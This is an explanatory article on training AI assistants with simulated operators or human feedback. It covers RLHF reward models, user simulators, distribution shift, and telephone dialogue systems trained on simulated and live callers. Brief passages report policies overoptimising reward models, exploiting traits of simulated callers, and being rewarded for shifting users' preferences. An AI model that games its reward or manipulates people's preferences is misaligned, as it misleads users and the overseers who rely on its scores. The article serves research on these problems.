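# Training AI assistants on simulated operators or on human feedback

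## What a simulated operator is and how human feedback is learned

An AI assistant is a program that does tasks at a person's request, such as answering questions, booking flights, editing text or writing code. Today's assistants run on large language models, networks that first learn to predict text and are then trained further, which shapes how they deal with people. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning. The assistant tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The assistant's rule for choosing what to do next is called its policy.

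To learn when to ask questions and which answers are good, an assistant needs someone to answer its questions and rate its answers. That person is the operator, who directs the assistant and judges its work. Researchers more often say "user", "human", "teacher" or "rater", and some AI companies use "operator" to mean a business that deploys a model. Developers can work with real people, learn from records of what people said and chose, or use a simulated operator, which is a program whose goals and preferences they choose.

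### The training loop

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in a form that fits most work in this field. The operator starts with an intent, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. The assistant sees only the messages so far, not the intent. The operator writes, the assistant replies, and the operator reacts to the reply, until the operator stops or the conversation reaches a limit, which Suh and colleagues set at five exchanges. A judge who knows the intent then scores the whole conversation, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards conversations that scored well.

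The assistant's ignorance of the intent is what makes this a problem of assistance. With the intent in view, it would only have to carry out an order. Without it, the assistant has to guess or ask, and every question costs the operator time. (The same ignorance defines the "assistance game", a formal model in which a machine works towards a person's goal without knowing what the goal is.)

A concrete case comes from M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took long written descriptions of photographs and used a language model to split each one into separate details. They then hid between one and fifteen of the details and turned the rest into a short request for a picture. The simulated operator was another language model that had the full description and instructions to answer questions but volunteer nothing. When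 the questions ended, the assistant wrote out its best guess at the full description, and a judge model checked it for the hidden details:

score = hidden details recovered / hidden details in total

An assistant that recovered seven out of ten details scored 0.7. The procedure ran 32 conversations for each request and compared each score with the average. Most conversations recovered the details that the assistant could guess from the request alone, so those details did little to raise a score above the average. A question that brought out a detail the other conversations had missed raised it a lot.

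### Two roles, three sources

The operator in this loop has two roles, which *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes. The partner produces the next turn, and the judge rates the work. One person usually does both, but training often separates them. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, give the example of a coding assistant that needs a conversation to find out what to build but is scored only on whether the finished program is correct. A poor partner leads the assistant into situations it will not meet in use, while a poor judge rewards the wrong behaviour, even in realistic situations.

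Developers can fill either role from a script, from a model fitted to human data, or with a live person.

| | Script | Model fitted to human data | Live person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner role | Hand-written rules, or a language model with a goal in its prompt | A model trained to predict people's next messages | A customer or a study participant |
| Judge role | A formula, a database check, or a language model with a scoring guide | A network trained on people's comparisons | The same person, or a paid rater |

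A scripted partner today is mostly a general language model prompted to act as a user. According to Lin and Tomlin, the prompt typically sets a goal (exchange size 6 shoes for size 7) and a manner (be concise). The prompt specifies much less than a set of rules would, and the rest comes from the underlying model's default behaviour. They describe a model playing a beginner in linear algebra that understands any explanation at once and sometimes corrects the teacher. Practising on such a student gives an AI tutor no incentive to learn to explain well.

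To build a data-fitted partner, developers train a model on logs of real conversations to predict what the person wrote next, given everything up to that point. Suh and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT, as did *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026). A model trained this way picks up vagueness and abrupt changes of direction that nobody would think to put in a prompt.

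The judge role is harder to learn from such logs because people rarely write down what they thought of an answer. When Naous and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro label about 239,000 user turns, it marked about 85% as neutral, 14% critical and just over 1% praise. They therefore had Gemini write a private reaction for each turn, including a rating from 1 to 5, and trained their simulator to produce that reaction before the next message. One model then fills both roles, which cut the computation for training an assistant by more than half. But the simulator learned from Gemini's interpretation of the users' reactions rather than ratings from the users themselves.

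### Why developers simulate at all

Training an assistant by reinforcement learning takes many conversations, and holding them with people is slow and expensive. To teach one small model one narrow skill, M R and colleagues trained for up to 300 rounds of 8 requests with 32 conversations each, or 76,800 conversations in all. When they later tested the assistant with people, a conversation took about seven minutes. At that pace, training with people would have taken some 9,000 hours and cost about $109,000 at the $12 an hour they paid.

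Simulation has advantages besides lower cost. A program can answer the same request 32 times without remembering its earlier attempts, which a person can't do. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) lists poor reproducibility and limited coverage, along with cost, among the drawbacks of human data. Suh and colleagues add that simulation spares people from dealing with half-trained systems.

### Fixed preferences

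A scripted operator normally has fixed preferences, which are goals and standards that its designers set before the interaction and that nothing in the interaction can change. Developers therefore know the right answer and can compute exactly how far an assistant fell short of it. They can also reuse the same operator with the same goal to test a second assistant, or the same assistant a week later.

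M R and colleagues compared a model before and after training. When a simulated operator answered one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, respectively. Training had improved the model's ability to ask questions but not its ability to guess, and telling these apart requires knowing which details were hidden.

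The skill carried over to people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants looked at a photograph, wrote their own request for a copy of it and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. The trained assistant produced pictures closer to the photograph than the untrained model did, after an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9. Rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534, even though the questions and answers were longer. This is good evidence that a script can be an adequate training partner. It is weaker evidence about fixed preferences, because participants could look at the photograph throughout, which kept their goal as stable as the simulator's. M R and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

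Outside such tasks, people change their minds, and assistants handle this badly. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned automatically graded tasks into dialogues in which the user replaces or withdraws earlier requirements. Across 627 cases, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the dialogues increased. On a general test set, adding a step that listed the requirements still in force before the model answered raised the mean from 0.367 to 0.467. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found substantial drops in performance across model families in a similar test.

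In both tests, though, the designers script the change of mind and know the final request in advance, so the original graders still work. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) loosens the assumption a little further. Its simulated user has a full set of wishes from the start but is unaware of some of them, and discovers them as the assistant makes proposals. If the undiscovered wish is a story with a cat and the assistant offers one with a dog, the simulator records a near miss, which can help the user recognise the wish.

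*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats discovery of that kind as the easier case, because the person has a true set of preferences for the assistant to aim at, even if they don't know it yet. The harder case is a person whose values change, through drift, choice or a transformative experience. There is then no single correct set of preferences, and it is unclear which version of the person the assistant should serve. The paper accepts static preferences as a reasonable assumption for short interactions that designers can separate from their social setting. The assumption fits exchanging a pair of shoes much better than a year of tutoring.

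The assistant may also cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training methods which assume static preferences can reward a system for shifting people's preferences in ways those people may not want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the system as becoming part of the process that generates the signals it is optimised for. If an operator's standards truly cannot change, training with that operator removes this incentive, because persuasion never alters the score. However, developers also cannot observe manipulation in that training or train against it.

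### Learning a judge from human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, avoids writing the preferences down. Developers estimate them from choices that people make. After Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had applied the idea to simulated robots and video games, OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022 set the standard recipe for language models. The researcher Nathan Lambert walks through it in his RLHF Book:

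1. Developers train a text-predicting model on examples of questions with good answers, until it reliably responds in that form.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number that accounts for these choices.
3. The first model writes many answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

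The second step needs an assumption about how a choice depends on underlying values, known as a preference model. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, that the person chooses A. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject. Equal rewards give 0.5, which represents indifference, and a difference of three points gives about 0.95. The formula also allows for error, since a person for whom A is better by one point will still choose B about 27 times in 100.

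Nobody observes the rewards themselves. The fitting procedure looks for numbers that make the recorded choices likely, and for each comparison it tries to reduce

loss = −log P(the answer the person chose)

Suppose the reward model gives A and B the scores 2 and 1. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the procedure changes the scores only a little. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the procedure raises B's score and lowers A's by much more. Over thousands of comparisons, the network learns which features chosen texts tend to have, and it can then score answers that no person has read.

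In the third step the policy maximises

expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how much the policy's answers differ from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation. A policy trained to maximise its score without this penalty eventually produces bad answers that score well, which is called overoptimisation.

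In this recipe, the policy has no partner to interact with. It answers prompts from a stored dataset and gets one score for each answer. During the reinforcement learning itself, a reward model, not a person, scores the answers, so "training on human feedback" usually means training against a model fitted to data.

Once fitted, the reward model's preferences stay fixed while the assistant learns, as a script's do, though they come from people rather than a designer. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem justifies using a single reward number, but only if preferences are complete and consistent. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions are met in RLHF. People's preferences drift during and after labelling, and they depend on context and on how the question is worded. They can also be circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.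 And they have many dimensions, such as honesty, tone and length, which the reward model reduces to one.

### Distribution shift

An assistant trained with one operator and used by another may meet situations it never practised. This difference between training and use is called distribution shift. Let J(policy, operator) be a policy's expected score with a given operator, meaning its average over many conversations. Training raises J(policy, simulated operator), but users care about J(policy, people). The gap between the two measures the effect of the shift.

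An invented example shows how the gap can mislead. An assistant has two policies. It can act immediately on the first message, which scores 1 if the message contains everything the task needs and 0 otherwise. Or it can ask a question first, which always scores 0.8 because the task succeeds but the operator loses some time. The scripted operator writes complete messages 95% of the time, while people do so 50% of the time.

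| Policy | J with the scripted operator | J with people |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Ask first | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Training picks the policy that acts at once, which is worse for people by 0.30. The training records don't show this, since the score of 0.95 looks excellent. The percentages are made up, but the kind of difference is real. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, a simulated customer opens with full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one typically writes, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah".

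A simulator can be useful without being accurate, as long as it ranks the policies in the right order. In the example, acting at once beats asking only when more than 80% of first messages are complete. A simulator that wrote complete messages 70% of the time would still be wrong about how often people do, but training on it would lead to the right policy, which is to ask.

A faulty judge can cause the same problem even when the simulated operator behaves as people do. Suppose the operator now writes complete messages 50% of the time, exactly as people do, but a lenient judge gives 0.7 to a failed task that people would score 0. Acting at once then appears to score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and training again favors it over asking.

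Real conversations run over several turns, and errors in the partner role can build up. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how large the gap can become. Let H be the number of turns, R the largest possible score per turn, and δ_i the difference at turn i between the simulator's probabilities for the next message and those of people. The difference is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for no overlap at all. Then

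|J(policy, people) − J(policy, simulator)| ≤ R × [H·δ_0 + (H − 1)·δ_1 + … + 1·δ_(H−1)]

An early error counts for more because it makes the rest of the conversation differ from the one a person would have had. If the simulator is equally wrong at every turn, the limit is 15 × R × δ for five turns and 55 × R × δ for ten, so it grows roughly with the square of the length. This is a worst case. Many policies will have a smaller gap, and in the invented example the policy that always asks has none. The growth with the square also depends on adding up a score for every turn. If a judge scores only the final result, the same argument gives a limit that grows in proportion to the length.

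Training on stored conversations instead of with a simulated partner has the same problem. Wang and colleagues derive a limit of the same form for this case and illustrate it with a mathematics tutor trained only on logs of good lessons. If the tutor makes a small mistake in its first turn and the student objects, the tutor is likely to make another mistake, because no log contains a lesson that went wrong in this way and it has not been trained to correct one.

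## Telephone dialogue systems trained on simulated callers, then on people

In the 2000s, research groups at Cambridge, Edinburgh and elsewhere built telephone systems that helped callers find a restaurant, bar or hotel. A speech recogniser turned the caller's words into text, and a second program reduced the text to dialogue acts, which are short codes for what the caller meant, such as inform(food=Chinese) or request(phone). The system's policy then chose an act in response, such as asking about the price range, checking that it had understood the area, or recommending a venue. Reinforcement learning could improve this policy. Most of these experiments gave 20 points for a successful call and took off one point per turn, so a five-turn call scored 15 if it succeeded and −5 if it failed.

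Speech recognition errors made the choice difficult. In a 2007 trial described below, the recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong, so the system could rarely be sure what the caller wanted. It therefore kept a probability for each possibility, say 0.6 for Chinese food and 0.3 for Japanese. These probabilities make up the belief state, and the mathematical model for choosing acts from them is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The policy had to learn a good act for every belief state it might reach. The standard method divided the belief states into small regions and learned a good act for each one separately. In 2010 Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues wrote in *Gaussian Processes for Fast Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Managers* that this took around 100,000 dialogues. A later experiment with paid callers collected 2,960 dialogues in 24 days, and at that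 pace 100,000 would have taken more than two years.

Researchers turned to simulated callers because recorded calls were too few and could not show how a caller would have reacted to a different question. A typical collection held about a thousand dialogues, and a new system had none, because collecting them required a working system.

### A caller made of a goal and a stack

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) described a simulated caller that needed no recordings. It became the standard simulator for training this kind of system until simulators built on language models replaced hand-written ones.

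The caller has a goal, made up of constraints that describe the venue to find and requests that list the information to ask for. It also has an agenda, a stack of dialogue acts still to perform. At the start of a call, the program draws a goal at random from the system's database, turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and puts a goodbye at the bottom of the stack. The caller then speaks by taking one or more acts off the top ("popping" them). The number popped is random, with small numbers the most likely, and represents how much the caller volunteers at once.

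Each item in the system's reply adds ("pushes") one new act to the top of the stack. A question pushes an answer, and a mistake pushes a correction. A clean-up step then removes duplicates and any request the system has already answered.

In Schatzmann and colleagues' example, the caller wants the name, address and phone number of a bar in the centre that serves beer. The table shows the stack at four points in the call.

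| Position | At the start | After a mishearing | After a check | After a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | inform: bar | correct: beer | confirm | request: phone |
| 2 | inform: beer | inform: cheap | inform: cheap | goodbye |
| 3 | inform: central | inform: central | inform: central | |
| 4 | request: name | request: name | request: name | |
| 5 | request: address | request: address | request: address | |
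| 6 | request: phone | request: phone | request: phone | |
| 7 | goodbye | goodbye | goodbye | |

The caller first pops two acts and asks for a bar serving beer. The system mishears this as a request for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulator pushes an answer to the question, "cheap", and then a correction on top of it. The caller pops only the correction and keeps the answer about price for a later turn, which gives the simulator a simple form of memory. When the system checks that it should look for beer, the simulator pushes a confirmation, and the caller pops three acts at once, saying yes, something cheap, in the centre. The system then recommends Murphy's on Main Square. This supplies a name and an address, so the clean-up removes both requests and leaves only the request for the phone number and the goodbye.

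The original goal did not mention price. A separate rule added "cheap" when the system asked. Such rules can add, change or drop a constraint. The designers set all the probabilities of these changes by hand, based on simple conditions like whether the system has just reported that nothing matches. The simulated caller is thus a scripted operator with nearly fixed preferences, which change only where a rule allows it.

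### The first trials with people

Lemon, Georgila and Henderson reported the earliest of these trials in *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* (2006). At the time, they knew of only one previous test of a learned dialogue policy on people. Their policy was learned from recorded flight-booking calls. With simulated callers fitted to the same recordings, it had scored 37% better than the best of the systems that handled the recorded calls.

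For the trial, the researchers moved the policy to a tourist information system called TownInfo. They treated booking a flight and finding a restaurant as the same form-filling task, so when the policy selected the question about destination city, the system asked for the type of food. Eighteen people each did ten tasks, five with the learned policy and five with one the researchers had written by hand, which made 180 dialogues. After each call, the caller wrote down the venue the system had offered and judged whether it matched the task.

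| | Hand-written policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that callers judged complete | 67.6% | 81.8% |
| System turns per call | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.67 |

The learned policy was 23.8% better on a score that combined completion and length. Lemon and colleagues regard this as consistent with the 37% measured in simulation. Both results favor the learned policy, but the percentages are not directly comparable because the task and the rival policy had changed. Callers were no more satisfied with the learned policy. Part of its advantage came from skipping questions when the system had trouble understanding the answers. This did little harm because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so the system could show all of them.

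The agenda-based simulator was tested the following year. The policy started at random and trained on 60,000 simulated dialogues, and its score levelled off at about 14 points after 25,000. In *Training a real-world POMDP-based Dialogue System*, Thomson, Schatzmann and colleagues describe a further round of training in which the program garbled 5% of the concepts to imitate recognition errors. Forty people, some of them not native speakers of English, then did four tasks each in a fictitious town. The system recommended a correct venue in 145 of the 160 calls (90.6%), after an average of 5.6 turns.

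This was strong evidence that a hand-written simulated caller could prepare a policy for real callers. However, the trial included no other policy for comparison, and a call counted as a success even if the caller never got the phone number. In one call, the caller asked for the telephone number "for that town", then corrected this to "for that hotel". The system replied that the hotel had five stars, and the caller had to ask again. The simulator could not produce this kind of mid-sentence correction because it exchanged dialogue acts with the system rather than words.

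### Simulators fitted to recorded calls

Once trials had produced recordings, researchers could ask whether a simulator that resembled people more closely would train better policies. They also needed a way to compare simulators without running a new trial each time. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues had proposed one in 2005, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. Their method, cross-simulator evaluation, trains a policy with one simulator and tests it with the others. A policy that has learned the quirks of one simulator should do badly with a different one. Schatzmann and colleagues found that a policy trained with a good simulator still performed well with poor ones.

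In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* (2010), Keizer, Gašić and colleagues kept the goal and the stack but estimated the probabilities from recordings. Their simulated caller makes random choices at 23 points, controlled by 27 numbers. For example, when the system offers a suitable venue, the caller may accept it and ask for the phone number, or change its goal. To set the numbers, they played the system's side of 541 recorded dialogues to the simulator many times and counted the choices that led it to do what the real caller had done.

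On 175 other dialogues, the fitted simulator used the types of act in much more realistic proportions. The distance between its distribution and that of the real callers, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 0.56 to 0.15. It was no better at matching what a particular caller did next, scoring 39.9 out of 100 against 40.2 for the hand-set version. This version of the method stopped at the first turn in a call that the simulator could not reproduce, and covered only 36% of the turns.

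Keizer and colleagues also built a version of the simulator that always made the most likely choice. It matched individual turns best, with a score of 47.4, but its distribution was the least realistic of the three. A policy trained on it performed well with that simulator but much worse with callers that varied. A policy also needs practice with less likely turns, so accuracy in predicting the next turn is a poor guide to a simulator's value for training.

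In the cross-simulator evaluation, each policy did best with the simulator it was trained on. Averaged over the simulators, the policy trained on the fitted simulator lost about as little performance as the one trained on the hand-set simulator. Keizer and colleagues expected the better fit to help with real callers but did not test this.

Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, did run it, with a simulator that learned far more from data. Its neural network wrote the caller's sentences word by word after training on 1,609 recorded dialogues with a restaurant system. Only the caller's goal was still scripted. The program drew it at random and changed it when the system reported that no restaurant matched. They trained five policies with this simulator and five with the agenda-based one, for 4,000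 dialogues each, and tested all ten with both simulators.

Paid callers tested two policies from each side, the one that had done best with the neural simulator and the one that had done best with the agenda-based simulator. They made 250 calls to each policy. The table gives success rates, which for the simulators are averages over the five policies.

| Trained with | Tested with agenda-based simulator | Tested with neural simulator | Tested with people |
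|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based simulator | 99.5% | 45.5% | 88.5% and 90.0% |
| Neural simulator | 94.0% | 96.6% | 91.8% and 93.4% |

Testing only with the agenda-based simulator would have put the wrong policies first, since the policies trained on it scored 99.5% there. Testing them with the neural simulator exposed their weakness but greatly exaggerated it. One agenda-trained policy succeeded in 71.5% of its calls with the neural simulator and 90.0% with people. Some of that gap may come from how success was measured, because the program checked simulated calls against the goal, while people reported whether their own calls had succeeded and were given only achievable tasks.

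There were signs that policies had overfitted to the simulators they trained with. Policies trained with the neural simulator succeeded in 97.3% of calls with the agenda-based one after 1,000 training dialogues, but only in 94.0% after 4,000. Within each pair tested on people, the better policy was the one that had done best with the simulator it had not trained with. That ranking could be chance, because with 250 calls per policy, each success rate has a standard error of nearly two points. It is still sound practice to choose a policy by its results with a simulator it has not trained with.

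### Learning from live callers

By 2010 there was an alternative to better simulators, which was to make learning fast enough for people. The Cambridge group did this with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. Here the function is Q(b, a), the total score the system can expect from the rest of the call if it performs act a in belief state b. The older method learned about each region of belief states on its own. A Gaussian process assumes that nearby belief states have similar values, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly a result in one affects the estimate in another:

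k(b, b′) = p² × exp(−distance(b, b′)² / 2σ²)

A later experiment set p to 4 and σ to 5, which gives two identical belief states a kernel value of 16. The value falls to 9.7 at a distance of 5, where a result for one state still carries over strongly to the other, and to about 0.2 at a distance of 15, where almost nothing does. So one call improves the estimates for many belief states that no caller has yet produced.

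The method also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, and the system can use this to choose what to try. It draws a random value for each possible act from the range that the estimate allows, then performs the act with the highest value. An act that the system has hardly tried has a wide range and is sometimes chosen, while one that has repeatedly failed has a narrow, low range and almost never is. This matters when the callers are people, because the usual way of exploring sometimes picks acts completely at random, including those that past results suggest are bad.

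In *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, Gašić and Young (2014) found that a policy trained with Gaussian processes on 10,000 simulated dialogues matched one trained with a standard method on 100,000.

Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues ran the first experiment with live callers in 2011. For *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, they recruited 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each caller received tasks such as finding a pub that had a television and allowed children, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of each call, the caller pressed 1 if they believed they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system started from a random policy and updated it after every call. After 680 dialogues, its success rate did not differ significantly from that of a policy fully trained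 with the simulator.

It did no better than that policy, though. Gašić and colleagues suggest that the simulator, which took several person-years to build, may have closely matched real callers. As the experiment went on to 2,960 dialogues, performance rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 dialogues instead of settling. Worse speech recognition explained part of the swing, but not why the callers' ratings, which had at first moved with the record of what the system had told them, began to diverge from it.

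The researchers knew each caller's task, so they could check the ratings. They checked those from the live experiment and from separate trials of a random policy and the simulator-trained policy.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Calls rated successful | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Calls in which the system gave everything the task required | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
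| Complete calls rated successful | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Incomplete calls rated successful | 26% | 57% | 68% |

The ratings became less informative as the policy improved. A random policy behaves so erratically that callers can easily tell when it has failed. When a system behaves sensibly, they find it harder to tell and tend to rate the call a success. These rating errors have a large effect on learning. With accurate ratings, completing the task is worth 20 points. With the ratings in the middle column, a complete call earned 0.94 × 20 = 18.8 points on average and an incomplete one 0.57 × 20 = 11.4, a difference of only 7.4 points.

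Callers rated calls inaccurately for several reasons. Many forgot part of the task, such as the postcode, so did not notice it was missing. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, add that paid callers worry that a bad rating will affect their pay, and that ordinary users may not want to be impolite. The task record is also flawed because it counts a call as incomplete when the caller forgot to ask for something the system would have provided.

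Two further tests suggested that the ratings had caused the trouble. In simulation, making the reward wrong 30% of the time did much more damage than making the system misunderstand up to half of what the caller meant. Gašić and colleagues then took 1,952 of the recorded dialogues and trained one policy on all of them and another on the 1,362 in which the rating agreed with the task record. The second policy did clearly better with simulated callers, despite having less data.

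The 2013 experiment, reported by Gašić, Breslin and colleagues in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, built this filter into the learning. Of 1,274 live dialogues, the system learned only from the 1,081 in which the rating and the record agreed. It described the belief state with 129 features, where the earlier system had used four. This time performance rose smoothly. The researchers then tested the policy from the first 1,000 dialogues on new callers, alongside two policies trained with the agenda-based simulator.

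| Training | Test calls | Calls rated successful | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 400 | 93.5% | 1.2 points |
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 397 | 91.2% | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 live dialogues | 410 | 96.8% | 0.9 points |

Training on live callers had produced a better policy with a tenth of the dialogues or fewer. But the live policy faced no distribution shift, because the test callers came from the same website and had the same kind of task as the training callers. The experiment also measured success by the callers' own ratings, which the 2011 experiment had shown to be lenient.

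The table also suggests too much simulated practice can hurt. Gašić and Young think the system may have used the longer training to exploit traits of the simulated caller that people lack. With errors this large, a difference of 2.3 points is weak evidence, but it fits what Kreyssig and colleagues later saw with their neural simulator. With the older, slower learning method, more practice still helped, raising success with people from 87.3% after 10,000 simulated dialogues to 91.8% after 100,000.

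### Asking for a rating only when in doubt

The filter works only when researchers have assigned the task. When a member of the public calls to find a restaurant, researchers have no record of the caller's goal to check the rating against. Many such callers would also hang up before giving a rating.

One solution is to train the dialogue system on calls with people but score those calls with a network trained in simulation. Each simulated caller has a known goal, so simulated calls can be labelled correctly, and the network can learn from them to recognise success without being given the goal. Su and colleagues trained such a network on 1,000 simulated dialogues and used it to score live calls. One weakness they found was that simulated failures differed from real ones, although successful calls looked much alike in both settings. Most failed simulated calls ran to the limit of 30 turns,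 whereas people gave up at many different points and for many different reasons.

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained the judge on live callers instead, at the same time as the policy. This was a reward model in the sense used for RLHF, a year before Christiano and colleagues trained theirs on people's comparisons. It worked as follows:

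1. A neural network compresses the whole call into 64 numbers. It learned to do this from 8,565 earlier calls, by reconstructing each call from its compressed form, so it needed no ratings.
2. A Gaussian process compares these numbers with those of calls that people have already rated, and estimates the probability that this caller would report success.
3. If the probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks the caller for a rating. The answer then trains both the reward model and the policy.
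4. If the probability lies outside that range, the system does not ask. It uses the reward model's own verdict to train the policy.

The system started by asking for a rating after every call, and it narrowed the range for asking over the first 50 calls. The Gaussian process also allowed for noise in the ratings, so one careless rating would not outweigh contrary ratings from several similar calls.

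Su and colleagues compared four sources of reward. For each source, they trained three policies on paid callers for 500 dialogues per policy, and they continued the training to 850 dialogues for two of the sources. The table shows how many callers reported success at two stages of the training.

| Source of reward | Dialogues 400–500 | Dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that agreed with the task record | 85.0% | |
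| Judge trained on simulated calls | 89.0% | |
| Every caller's rating | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Reward model that asks when uncertain | 91.7% | 90.9% |

At the first stage, the last three did not differ significantly. At the second stage, the reward model was significantly better than using every rating, and it needed only about 150 ratings per policy rather than one for every call. The filter that had worked well in 2013 came last and needed about 700 calls to obtain 500 usable ones.

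The reward model was much better at recognising success than failure. Across the three runs, it classified 2,096 calls without asking the caller. Callers agreed with every failure it predicted, but they considered 204 of the calls failures, and it detected only 52% of these and classified the others as successes. Most calls were succeeding by then, so it had few failures to learn from.

Its standard of success was still the caller's opinion. Allowing for noise helps when careless callers err in both directions, because the errors partly cancel out. But the errors in the 2011 ratings were mostly lenient, with callers approving more than half of the incomplete calls. A model that learns from such ratings will learn the same leniency, and this experiment could not have revealed it because the success rates in the table are also callers' ratings.

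## A scripted judge and human contractors on the same robot and game tasks

In the telephone experiments, the simulated caller both spoke to the system and determined its score, so either role could have caused a policy's weaknesses. In simulated robot tasks and video games, the operator only watches and judges, so researchers can replace the judge without changing anything else. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, training the same learning system separately on a program's judgements and on those of paid contractors.

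### The oracle and the contractors

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as hopping, running, swimming and balancing a pole, and seven Atari games. Every task had a built-in reward, such as points for passing a car, but the policy never received it, and the researchers blacked out the score on the game screen. The policy learned from comparisons instead. The judge compared two clips of its behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula then scored everything the policy did. The judges' answers covered less than 1% of its behaviour. Labelling continued throughout training, so new clips showed what the policy was doing at the time.

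The scripted judge, which Christiano and colleagues call a synthetic oracle, was a program that added up the built-in reward in each clip and always chose the clip with the larger total. If the totals were equal, it reported a tie.

The contractors knew nothing about the learning system. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen", and a short guide explained what this meant for each task. For the hopping robot, they had to judge first by whether its centre moved to the right, and use its height to break ties. Contractors who judged games first played the game themselves for five minutes. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

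The guide brought the contractors' standard close to the oracle's. The robots' built-in rewards had included a penalty for using too much force, which the researchers also removed because a viewer cannot see force. The experiment therefore tested how well people apply a standard that a program can compute exactly, rather than what they would have wanted the robots to do.

People sometimes give the wrong answer even when the right one is obvious. The Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for this, because its probability of error shrinks towards zero as the difference between the clips grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time:

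P(person picks A) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption implies an error rate of at least 5%. Suppose the reward model scores clip A ten points above clip B and the person picks B. Under the plain formula, the loss is about 10, and fitting pulls the two scores strongly together. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3, and fitting barely changes the scores because the formula counts the answer as a probable mistake.

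### How people compared with the oracle

On the robot tasks, the researchers compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from the oracle. A policy trained with 700 labels nearly matched one trained directly on the built-in reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient.

The games needed more labels than the robot tasks, and people gave 5,500 for each game. On most games, training on these labels worked about as well as training on 5,500 labels from the scripted judge or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the shortfall: mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and uneven working hours, which can concentrate many labels on the same short stage of the policy's development.

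Human feedback worked better than the oracle's on Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right. The guide told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright and to consider speed only as a tie-breaker. Standing is a useful step towards walking, so the policy could learn from their feedback before it could walk. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. Much of the advantage therefore came from the guide the researchers wrote, and an oracle programmed with the same priorities might have done as well.

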